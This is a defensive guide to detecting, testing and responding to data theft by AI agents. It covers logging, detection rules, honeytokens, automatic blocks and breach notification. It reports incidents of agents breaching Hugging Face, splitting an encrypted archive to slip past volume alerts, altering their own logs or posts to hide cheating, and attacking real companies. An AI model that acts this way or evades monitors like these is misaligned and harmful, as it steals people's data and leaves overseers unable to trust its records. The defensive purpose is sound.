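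The number of actions was itself a problem. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's warning that agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The company used language models to analyse the log, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company.

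A transcript also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the copy that its graders and monitors used. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless after somebody challenged it. The example company sends each tool call to a log outside the agent's virtual machine before the tool runs, so the record exists even if the agent deletes its own copy.

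OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which other models read an agent's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, since the agents often described their intentions openly. But OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its monitoring, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar case.

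### Tying a query to an agent, a task and a person

At OpenAI, many test runs shared one credential for the package server, so records of its use could not by themselves identify the agent responsible. Giving each agent a separate account helps, but an agent may work on several tasks for different people in a day, so the account alone may not identify the task or the person.

knightmare suggests putting one identifier on every record that belongs to a task, including tool calls, processes, network connections and uses of credentials. An existing standard for software monitoring, OpenTelemetry, already supports this, so a company does not need a special product for AI agents.

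The example company starts each task with a small launcher program, which assigns a task number and records the developer's name and request. The launcher then creates a temporary database account for that task, which inherits the agents' usual grants and expires after an hour. For cloud access, AWS lets the launcher attach a "source identity" to temporary credentials. The agent cannot change it during the session, and CloudTrail includes it in each record. The proxy gives each virtual machine its own login, which the launcher also links to the task number. For a scheduled task, the launcher records a named owner instead of the developer who made the request.

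The agent must not supply the identifier itself. PostgreSQL lets a client program set its own name, and many companies use this field to label connections. The field is useful for finding slow queries, but it is not reliable evidence of who connected, because an agent or an intruder can enter any name.

The company can use these records to investigate why an agent's account read every table at two in the morning. If the task number leads to a developer's request for test data, the agent probably misunderstood the request. If the transcript contains hostile text just before the first query, somebody probably misdirected the agent. If the credential was used from an unfamiliar machine and the transcript has no matching query, somebody probably stole the credential.

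All the systems need accurate clocks so that investigators can compare their logs. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, the agent listed the tables eight seconds before it read the first one. If two systems' clocks differed by ten seconds, an investigator could get the order of those events wrong.

Logs can also become another copy of the data. A statement may contain a customer's email address, and a transcript may contain whole rows or a password. Instead of the values themselves, knightmare recommends recording a reference to a secret, or a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of a tool's inputs. A hash of something guessable, such as a phone number, offers little protection, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

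### Keeping logs where the agent cannot change them

The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI included credentials for a security tool, which shows why logs need to be separate from the systems they cover. As with its backups, the example company sends its logs to a separate AWS account through programs that can only add entries. A retention lock prevents early deletion, and an organisation-wide policy stops anyone in the production account from turning CloudTrail off.

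CloudTrail can also produce a signed summary every hour, with a hash of each log file from that hour and a link to the previous summary. If somebody alters or removes a log file, the logs no longer match the summary, and removing a summary breaks the chain. The summaries reveal tampering but don't restore missing records, so the company still needs the lock.

An intruder may find it easier to stop a log than to alter it, so the company raises an alarm if a source that normally sends records every minute sends none for ten minutes. Restarts and network faults will cause false alarms, but engineers can dismiss most of them quickly.

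Logs also expire. RDS keeps PostgreSQL's logs on the database server for three days by default. If a theft took place on a Friday evening and an engineer started looking on Tuesday morning, the relevant entries would be gone unless the company had copied them elsewhere.

*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) shows how missing records can limit an investigation. Their firm, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours studying reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The team could not rule out access to sensitive data because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible. The team used only public information, and the organisations' own logs may show whether the agents accessed sensitive data.

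Ninety days of those logs might not be enough. When Majid and colleagues published on 1 October, a 90-day log would have started in early July and missed about half of the period. When Anthropic began its search on 23 July, a 90-day log would have started on 24 April and could have missed Anthropic's earliest incidents. The example company keeps its control-plane, file and network records, and its agents' statements, for a year. It deletes full transcripts after 90 days unless investigators need them, because they hold more personal data.

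### Detecting a dump

A dump reads every table, so the simplest rule is to count the tables an account reads in a short time. If the example company has 200 tables and its staff and reporting jobs never read more than 40 in ten minutes, an alarm at 100 should catch a full dump without interrupting normal work. pg_dump provides an earlier sign, because it locks all the tables it will copy before it starts copying, and a log of all statements will include these locks.

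This rule would have missed the theft that Sysdig recorded, in which the agent read six tables. The company needs a second rule that raises an alarm whenever any account except the product's own reads a table that holds passwords, session tokens or keys. A third rule, for the company's agent, raises an alarm after refused queries on several different tables.

The nightly backup always triggers the first two rules. The company exempts the job only when it connects from its own machine at its usual time, since a blanket exemption would also cover a thief who had the job's password. Database upgrades and new reporting tools cause occasional false alarms. The rule on refused queries produces more of them because coding agents often guess table names, so the company sets the threshold at five tables per session and adjusts it after a month. Listing the tables is too common to justify an alarm,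 as many agents do it at the start of every task.

### Detecting a shared snapshot

The company's most reliable rule raises an alert when a snapshot is shared with an account that is not on a short list of the company's own accounts. It is reliable because few legitimate events look like this. False alarms occur perhaps twice a year, because of a new recovery account or a planned move to another provider, and the person who planned the change can explain them.

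The detection rule should search for refused requests to share a snapshot as well as successful ones. The example company has banned sharing, so no request should succeed, but an agent that tries to share a snapshot has either misunderstood its task or come under someone else's control. The same rule covers snapshot exports and changes to encryption key policies.

If sharing succeeds, any copying by the other account appears in that account's log, which the company cannot see. If the snapshot is encrypted, however, the other account must also use the company's key, and the company's own CloudTrail records that use. That record can show whether somebody has copied the snapshot or only received permission to copy it.

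### Detecting unusual outbound volume

The volume rule compares the amount of data an agent sends to each destination with the amount it usually sends there. Large but legitimate uploads, such as a new set of test images or a software release, trigger the rule. Permanently raising the limit would let thefts of the same size pass the rule, so the company approves these uploads one at a time.

A detection rule that is rarely wrong can still produce many false alarms. If a large company runs 2,000 agent sessions a day and the rule wrongly flags one in 1,000, it produces two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If one real theft occurs that year, the chance that a given alarm is the real one is about 0.14 per cent, and people will soon stop checking. The company could page someone only when a second signal, such as a read of a sensitive table, appears in the same session. If that signal appears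 by chance in 1 per cent of sessions, false pages would fall to about seven a year. The real figure would be higher, because the same legitimate job often causes both signals.

Rules that alert on transfer volume miss small transfers. OpenAI reports that an agent encrypted a private 16 MB archive from Hugging Face, split it into five parts of around 3 MB each, and uploaded them to a public dataset on the same platform, a destination with a good reputation. Elastic's rule for processes that encode or split data before connecting to the network is better suited to this case, but it also reacts to ordinary compression, so it works best as a second signal.

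### Counting by credential instead of by address

Many older rules count requests from each network address. Clark reports that the intruder in Sysdig's case made 12 cloud requests for a stored login key in 22 seconds, spread over 11 addresses. No address can have made more than two, so a rule that allowed five requests per address would have detected nothing. Counting requests per credential would have found all 12.

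Elastic offers rules that detect a cloud token used from several IP addresses and a long-lived key used from a new one. People who travel or switch networks trigger these rules, as do programs that run on changing cloud servers. The example company's agent always connects from the same address, so any use of its credentials from a second address is nearly always worth paging someone about.

Elastic also lists behaviours that suggest an agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled command with a malformed one. These are useful in an investigation, but a company that uses coding agents will see them every day. Elastic recommends focusing on outcomes, such as the collection of credentials or a connection to an unusual destination, and keeping the rules that detect them on even for approved agents. Its claims of coverage are less well supported than this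 advice, because it sells the rules and tested its tool for combining alerts on mock data modelled on the Hugging Face attack.

### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a planted fake record, file or credential whose use raises an alarm. It works without a model of normal behaviour because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its research systems.

The example company plants three decoys. The first is a cloud key with no permissions, left in an old configuration file. CloudTrail records any attempt to use it. The second is a database table whose name suggests that it holds API keys. No account has been granted access to it, so a query leaves a refusal in the log. The third is a fake customer in the real customer table, with an email address that appears nowhere else.

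PostgreSQL cannot run a program when somebody reads a particular row, so the company looks for the fake customer's email address outside the database. The proxy searches outgoing requests for the address, though encryption defeats this search. The company also monitors the address's mailbox, which works even if the data was encrypted when it left. A message there is good evidence that customer data has leaked, but it may arrive months later.

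Security scanners that look for forgotten keys will find a decoy key and may test it. Coding agents may also try it while fixing a login error, which isn't theft but does show that the agent used a key it was not given. The nightly backup has to skip the decoy table, since the backup job could otherwise fail or trigger the alarm. Marketing emails will reach the fake customer unless the company excludes it from mailings. Only a few people should know which items are fake, and the list must not be in a repository that agents read.

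### How much can leave before an alarm

AWS's network flow records cover periods of up to ten minutes by default. At 1 Gbit/s, an agent can send 75 GB in ten minutes, so three-quarters of the example company's backup could leave before the first record is complete. AWS then often takes around five minutes to deliver the record. The company can choose one-minute records, but the delivery delay remains. The figures below assume the agent sends at full speed with no cap.

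| What has to happen first | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy counts 1 GB passing through it | 8 seconds | 1 GB |
| A one-minute flow record closes | 1 minute | 7.5 GB |
| AWS delivers that record | 6 minutes | 45 GB |
| A ten-minute flow record closes | 10 minutes | 75 GB |
| AWS delivers that record | 15 minutes | The whole 100 GB backup |
| A person takes 30 minutes to decide | 30 minutes | The whole backup, with time to send it again |

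Transferring the customer table takes 16 seconds, so no flow record would arrive in time to stop it. Flow records are useful for measuring a loss afterwards and for noticing slow transfers. Stopping a fast transfer requires a control that acts on the data as it passes.

Control-plane records have a similar delay, typically about five minutes for CloudTrail. In the Sysdig case, the intruder's first cloud request came at 19:26:31 and the first database query at 19:31:53. If one of the stolen keys had been a honeytoken, an alert after five minutes would have arrived about 20 seconds before the agent listed the tables. Only a program could have blocked the database account in that time.

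### Which rules should block automatically

Under its new policy, OpenAI will pause an activity if its staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. The policy is sensible because uncertainty now leads to a pause, whereas in June it led to further waiting. For a database, half an hour is too long unless other controls restrict how much data can leave in that time. The example company's proxy caps would limit the loss to 1 GB.

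Whether to block automatically depends on what a mistaken block would interrupt. Pausing a coding agent delays a developer by a few minutes, but blocking the product's own database account would take the product offline. An attacker who learned the rule could trigger it to cause that outage on purpose.

| Signal | Automatic action | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is refused access to five tables in a session | End the agent's session | A developer restarts a task |
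| A person's or reporting account reads 100 tables in ten minutes | Close its connections and block new ones | A report arrives late |
| Snapshot shared outside the company | Remove the other account and its access to the key | A planned move stops for an hour |
| Agent exceeds its outbound limit | Proxy refuses further uploads | A developer asks for approval |
| Agent touches a honeytoken | End the session and revoke all its credentials | A developer restarts a task |
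| Product's account connects from an unknown address | Refuse that connection only, and page an engineer | A new server cannot start until someone approves it |

The database action has to close existing connections as well as block new ones, because changing a user's password in PostgreSQL does not disconnect that user's open sessions. Removing an outside account's access to a snapshot does not delete a copy the account has already made, so the company relies mainly on its ban on sharing.

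Each automatic action also pages the on-call engineer, including at weekends, with the task number, the developer's name and the last few tool calls. The engineer has the authority to keep the agent stopped without first proving theft.

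## Testing the controls and responding to a loss

The example company's controls are meant to stop its agent from opening a backup, sharing a snapshot or sending out more than 1 GB a day. The company won't know whether they work until somebody attempts each of these actions with the agent's credentials. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, similarly tells companies in its February 2026 guide to AI agents to choose measures based on evidence. It warns that piling up measures without evidence is "security theatre".

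### Setting up a safe test

The company creates a database of 4 million invented customers, the same number as in production, so that limits on rows and volume apply as they would in a real theft. It also makes a 2 GB fake backup, twice the agent's daily allowance. Every invented customer has an email address at a domain the company uses for nothing else, so staff can recognise stray test data years later.

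To receive the data, the company opens its own accounts at AWS, its model provider and its code-hosting service. It keeps these accounts outside its main organisation at each supplier, because rules that block outside accounts would not apply to one inside. It also sets up a test server that records every connection and name lookup it receives. Before starting, it checks each supplier's rules on security testing.

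The company runs most of the tests in a copy of production built from the same configuration files. The copy may differ in ways nobody has noticed, so the company repeats the tests in production, using only the fake backup and a snapshot of the invented database. For the real customer table, an administrator looks up the agent's permissions instead of trying to read any rows.

An ordinary program makes the test requests, using the agent's credentials on the agent's virtual machine. If the company asked the agent itself to send out a backup, the agent might refuse, and the tester wouldn't learn that the route was open. The tester also makes each request under an identity that has permission, to confirm that the request works. Otherwise, a misspelt bucket name or an expired token could make it look as if the controls had blocked the request.

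The company then tests the agent itself by planting hostile text in invented support tickets. One run is weak evidence because, as the AEPD warns, an agent can act differently each time it receives the same input. An attack that works one time in 20 has about a 36 per cent chance of failing in all of 20 runs. The company would need 59 runs without a successful attack to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below one in 20. It therefore uses the program's results to decide whether to accept its controls, and the agent's results to compare models.

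### What counts as a pass

To pass the company's test, a control must refuse any transfer over a route the agent has no legitimate need to use. On routes the agent does need, a control can pass by stopping the transfer at a set volume or, for small amounts of data, by recording it.

| Route | Result that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Agent reads tables and uploads them | Database refuses the customer table; proxy refuses unlisted destinations; reads of the permitted views are only recorded |
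| Agent fetches the nightly backup | Storage service refuses |
| Database server exports a query result | Database refuses |
| RDS exports a snapshot | AWS refuses, and an engineer gets an alert within ten minutes |
| Another account receives a snapshot | AWS refuses, and an engineer gets an alert within ten minutes |
| Data leaves in small pieces | Proxy stops it at the destination's daily cap; smaller amounts are only recorded |

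Every refusal also has to appear in a log with the agent's task number, or the company would never learn of a real attempt.

Controls that pass the test can still allow a serious loss. The cap for documentation sites is 30 MB, enough for about 60,000 records from the compressed customer table. The agent's narrow database access makes such a loss unlikely, but it could happen if the agent found a forgotten backup.

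A record is useful only if someone reads it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls logs that nobody queries "archaeology". A recorded result passes only if a reviewer who doesn't know when the test took place finds the record within one working day.

### Confirming that a closed network is closed

In the tests where Claude attacked real companies, it had been told that it had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew this. Anthropic says that checking every access path beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

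As well as reading the firewall rules, the tester has to try to connect out from a machine set up exactly as the agent's will be, because traffic may take a path the rules don't cover. The attempts should cover direct connections, name lookups, the proxy, the package mirror and the MCP server. The tester then checks whether anything reached the company's test server. An error message on the agent's machine doesn't prove that the request was blocked, because the request may have got out and only the reply failed.

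The example company's launch program now runs a short version of this check before each agent session. If anything reaches the test server, the session does not start.

### When to repeat the tests

The AEPD recommends "golden" tests, which use fixed procedures and data and compare each result with one known to be correct. The company can rerun them after any change and review only the results that differ.

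Adding a tool requires repeating the network and small-transfer tests, because the tool may connect from a different machine or write where outsiders can read. Adding a permission requires repeating the tests for every route that uses it, and changing the model requires repeating the hostile-text tests. The AEPD advises companies to control when updates go into production and to be able to restore the previous version. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the company should ask for a fixed version or run the tests on a schedule.

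The example company also runs the full set every three months, since people change settings without telling anyone. One run takes place on a Saturday, and only a manager knows in advance, so that it tests how quickly the on-call engineer responds. The AEPD also recommends regular audits of human supervision. The company occasionally sends its export approver a plausible but clearly excessive request for invented data to see whether the approver accepts it.

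### The example company's acceptance test

| Test | Required result | First run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the agent's rights on the real customer table | None | Pass |
| Fetch the fake backup from the backup account | Refused and logged | Pass |
| Export invented data from the server, then from a snapshot | Both refused; alert for the snapshot within 10 minutes | Pass, alert after 5 minutes |
| Share the invented database's snapshot with the receiving account | Refused; alert within 10 minutes | Pass, alert after 6 minutes |
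| Upload the fake backup with the receiving account's storage key | Refused | Pass |
| Send text to the model provider with the receiving account's key | Refused | Pass |
| Send invented rows to a test site with the documentation sites' cap | Stopped at 30 MB | Pass |
| Read the agent's permitted views | Reviewer finds the record within a day | Pass, found in 3 hours |
| Try to reach the test server from every machine the agent can use | Nothing arrives | **Fail:** a name lookup arrived from the MCP server's machine |

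The company had given the agent's virtual machine a name server that resolves only internal names, but the MCP server's machine still used AWS's built-in name server, which forwards lookups to the internet. That machine's outbound rules looked correct, but AWS's security groups don't filter traffic to the built-in name server. The company turns on AWS's separate firewall for name lookups, allows only internal names, and repeats the test from every machine. Nothing arrives this time, so the company accepts the controls.

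### Official guidance on testing agents

NIST's work on testing is more useful than that of OWASP (a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security) or the national cyber agencies for measuring how often an agent obeys hostile text. In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute described tests that included tricking an agent into sending out large amounts of a user's data. New attacks written for the model tested raised the success rate from 11 to 81 per cent. In a separate comparison, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. The model is long out of date, but the results are a good reason to write new attacks for each model and try them repeatedly.

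OWASP's 2025 guide to red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, covers the model, the software around it, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the running system. OWASP also lists ten main risks for agents, including misuse of tools and abuse of identities and privileges, both of which matter for database theft. A company can use the list to check for missing tests, but it must set its own limits on rows and megabytes.

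The national agencies put less trust in test results. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. According to the technology company TinyFish, the agencies advise that until evaluation methods mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TinyFish takes this as advice to design for recovery. Designing for recovery works for deletion, which a company can reverse, but not for theft, so the advice on containment matters more here.

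A company can use NIST's methods to compare models and OWASP's list to find gaps. As the agencies advise, it should not treat a good test result as a reason to give an agent more access.

### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

When an alarm turns out to be real, the company's first job is to stop more data from leaving. Letslaw, a Spanish law firm, similarly advises companies to respond to any breach by containing the damage and isolating the affected systems before looking for the cause.

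The engineer disconnects the agent's virtual machine from the network and pauses it rather than deleting it, which would destroy evidence in memory and on disk. Stopping the agent may not stop the transfer, because a script it started could be running on another machine, or the cloud provider could be writing an export in the background. The engineer has to find and cancel those jobs separately. If an intruder is running the agent elsewhere, the company can't stop it directly and starts by revoking the credentials it uses.

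The engineer then disables the agent's database account, closes its open connections, and revokes its cloud credentials and other tokens. AWS cannot revoke a single temporary credential, but an administrator can block every credential issued for a role before a chosen time. This also interrupts legitimate programs using the role until they request new credentials. The engineer also looks for accounts, keys and sharing links that the agent created, since these may keep working after its own credentials are revoked.

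For a shared snapshot, the engineer removes the outside account from the list of permitted accounts and revokes its access to the encryption key. This prevents new copies but does not affect any the outsider has already made.

### Preserving records and establishing what left

The company next suspends automatic deletion of logs and transcripts and copies any that are about to expire. It also asks its suppliers to preserve their records. Lowenstein Sandler points out that whoever caused an incident may hold the main evidence and may not look at it until something else prompts them to. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, so the firm overstates when it says that the victims of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents failed to identify the activity. The claim is true of the two organisations that Anthropic reached.

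Investigators should keep separate lists of what the agent read and what left the company. Suppose the example company's agent found a forgotten, unencrypted backup and read the whole 100 GB. The account check then failed to block an upload to an outsider's account at the model provider, and the proxy recorded 700 MB going out. The agent had encrypted the upload, so nobody can tell which part of the backup it sent.

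The company can prove from its records only that 700 MB of data left. If all of it came from the customer table, it could cover 35 per cent of the customers, or about 1.4 million people. The company doesn't know which customers those would be, so it has to treat all 4 million as possibly affected. It also has to assume that every password and key in the backup was taken, because a complete list of them would easily fit in 700 MB.

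### Why a stolen backup cannot be recalled

Anyone who receives a backup can copy it again, and the company can't count the copies. The company should still ask the receiving service to delete the file and provide its access records. Quick deletion may prevent further downloads, and the records may show that nobody else opened the file, but they can't show what somebody did with a copy after downloading it. A thief's promise to delete the data isn't proof of deletion, even if the company paid for it.

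If a stolen copy is encrypted and the thief has no key, as with the example company's nightly dumps, the thief shouldn't be able to read the data. Before relying on this, the company has to confirm that the encryption is sound, that the private key never left its storage, and that the agent didn't also take a readable copy.

A thief who keeps the encrypted file can read it if the private key leaks, even three years later. The company can reduce this risk by re-encrypting the backups it still needs under a new key and then destroying every copy of the old key.

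### Replacing every secret in the backup

The service that issued a stolen key has to cancel it, because the key still works after the company deletes it from the database. To find every secret in the stolen backup, the company restores the same backup in its isolated recovery account and searches it there, because the live database might no longer contain a key that a developer removed but never cancelled.

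The first keys to replace after a backup is stolen are those that give access to other systems, especially cloud keys, payment keys and the keys that the product uses to sign login tokens. Someone with a signing key may be able to forge a login for any customer. Engineers normally put a new key in place before cancelling the old one, to avoid an outage. After a theft, it may be better to cancel the most dangerous keys immediately, even if that causes an outage.

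The company then ends every customer's login session so stolen session tokens stop working. Customers also need to choose new passwords, because a thief can test guesses against the stolen password hashes for as long as they like. If the backup includes the secrets used to generate customers' one-time login codes, the company has to replace those too.

At 15 minutes per key, one engineer would need 34 hours to replace 136 stolen keys, the number that agents read in one secret at Hugging Face. A company that has a script for each type of key could replace them much faster. Engineers should check that each old key no longer works and search the key's records for any use since the theft. The company cannot replace customers' names and birth dates, so those customers remain at risk even after it has replaced all the keys.

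### The 72-hour rule

Notification comes last because it depends on the other steps, but it may be due before they are finished. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

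The AEPD's *Notification of a personal data breach to the Supervisory Authority* defines a breach broadly enough to include accidental loss and unauthorised access, so an agent's mistaken upload can count as a breach even without an attacker. According to the same page, companies must notify the authority when a breach is likely to put people at risk. The GDPR is stricter and requires notification unless a risk is unlikely. A company that cannot tell what data left should therefore normally notify the authority.

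European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been affected, and the company then has 72 hours to notify the regulator. If the example company's agent sends out customer records at six on a Friday evening, and an engineer confirms this at nine on Monday morning, the notice is due by nine on Thursday morning. Weekends count towards the 72 hours. The company can send what it knows and add details later, but it has to explain why if the notice is late. The notice should describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences, and what the company is doing about them.

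If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the company also has to tell them without undue delay. It may not have to if encryption makes the data unreadable to whoever has it. Losing a well-encrypted backup may not require notice to the regulator either, if the key is safe and another copy is available. The company still has to record the breach and its reasons for not giving notice.

The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reporting to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Hickman, a lawyer at White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make little difference to most companies, because first reports will still be brief. The higher threshold could matter more, since a small leak without names might no longer need reporting.

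The member states agreed their position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). As of November, no obligation had changed (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), so companies should plan for the 72-hour deadline.

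### What Spain's regulator has said about agents

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, received 2,765 breach notifications in 2025, according to Linklaters' *Spain's 2025 data breach landscape*. In September 2026, it announced its first notification of a breach involving an attack by an AI agent. Francisco Pérez Bes cautions in the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* that the facts come from the affected organisation and still need analysis, and that one case does not establish a trend.

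He nevertheless wants companies to include such attacks in their risk assessments and review how quickly they respond, as Muncaster reports. Two weeks later, the AEPD's *Offensive AI* warned that agents can cut the average time between a break-in and data theft to minutes. The intrusion Sysdig recorded fits that description. At that speed, a response plan that begins with a meeting is too slow. The AEPD's February guide recommends automatic cut-offs that stop an agent when it attempts to access or transfer data in bulk. It also recommends that companies assume failures will happen and decide beforehand who will deal with them.

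### When the agent belongs to a supplier

If the example company runs its agent entirely on its own machines, it alone answers to the regulator for what the agent does with customer data. If a supplier provides the agent as a service and handles that data on the company's behalf, the AEPD classes the supplier as a processor. The company is still the controller, responsible for choosing the supplier, checking the contract and notifying the regulator. The supplier has its own legal duties, including telling the company about a breach without undue delay. If the supplier uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model without permission, it can become the controller for that use.

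The AEPD also warns companies against blaming the person assigned to supervise the agent. An employee who approves a bad export has some responsibility, but this doesn't excuse a company that gave the employee 60 requests a day to check.

An intruder's use of a well-known model does not by itself make the model's supplier responsible. Pérez Bes notes that such use doesn't show that anyone compromised the supplier's systems or designed the tool for crime. The organisation that lost the data has to notify its regulator no matter who ran the agent.

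Contracts can shorten the wait for information. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether agreements with model providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in the supplier's systems and reach the customer's. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday. The example company asks its suppliers for notice within 24 hours, a named contact at weekends, and the relevant logs. It still needs its own alarms, because in incidents like these the agent could easily belong to a company it has no contract with.
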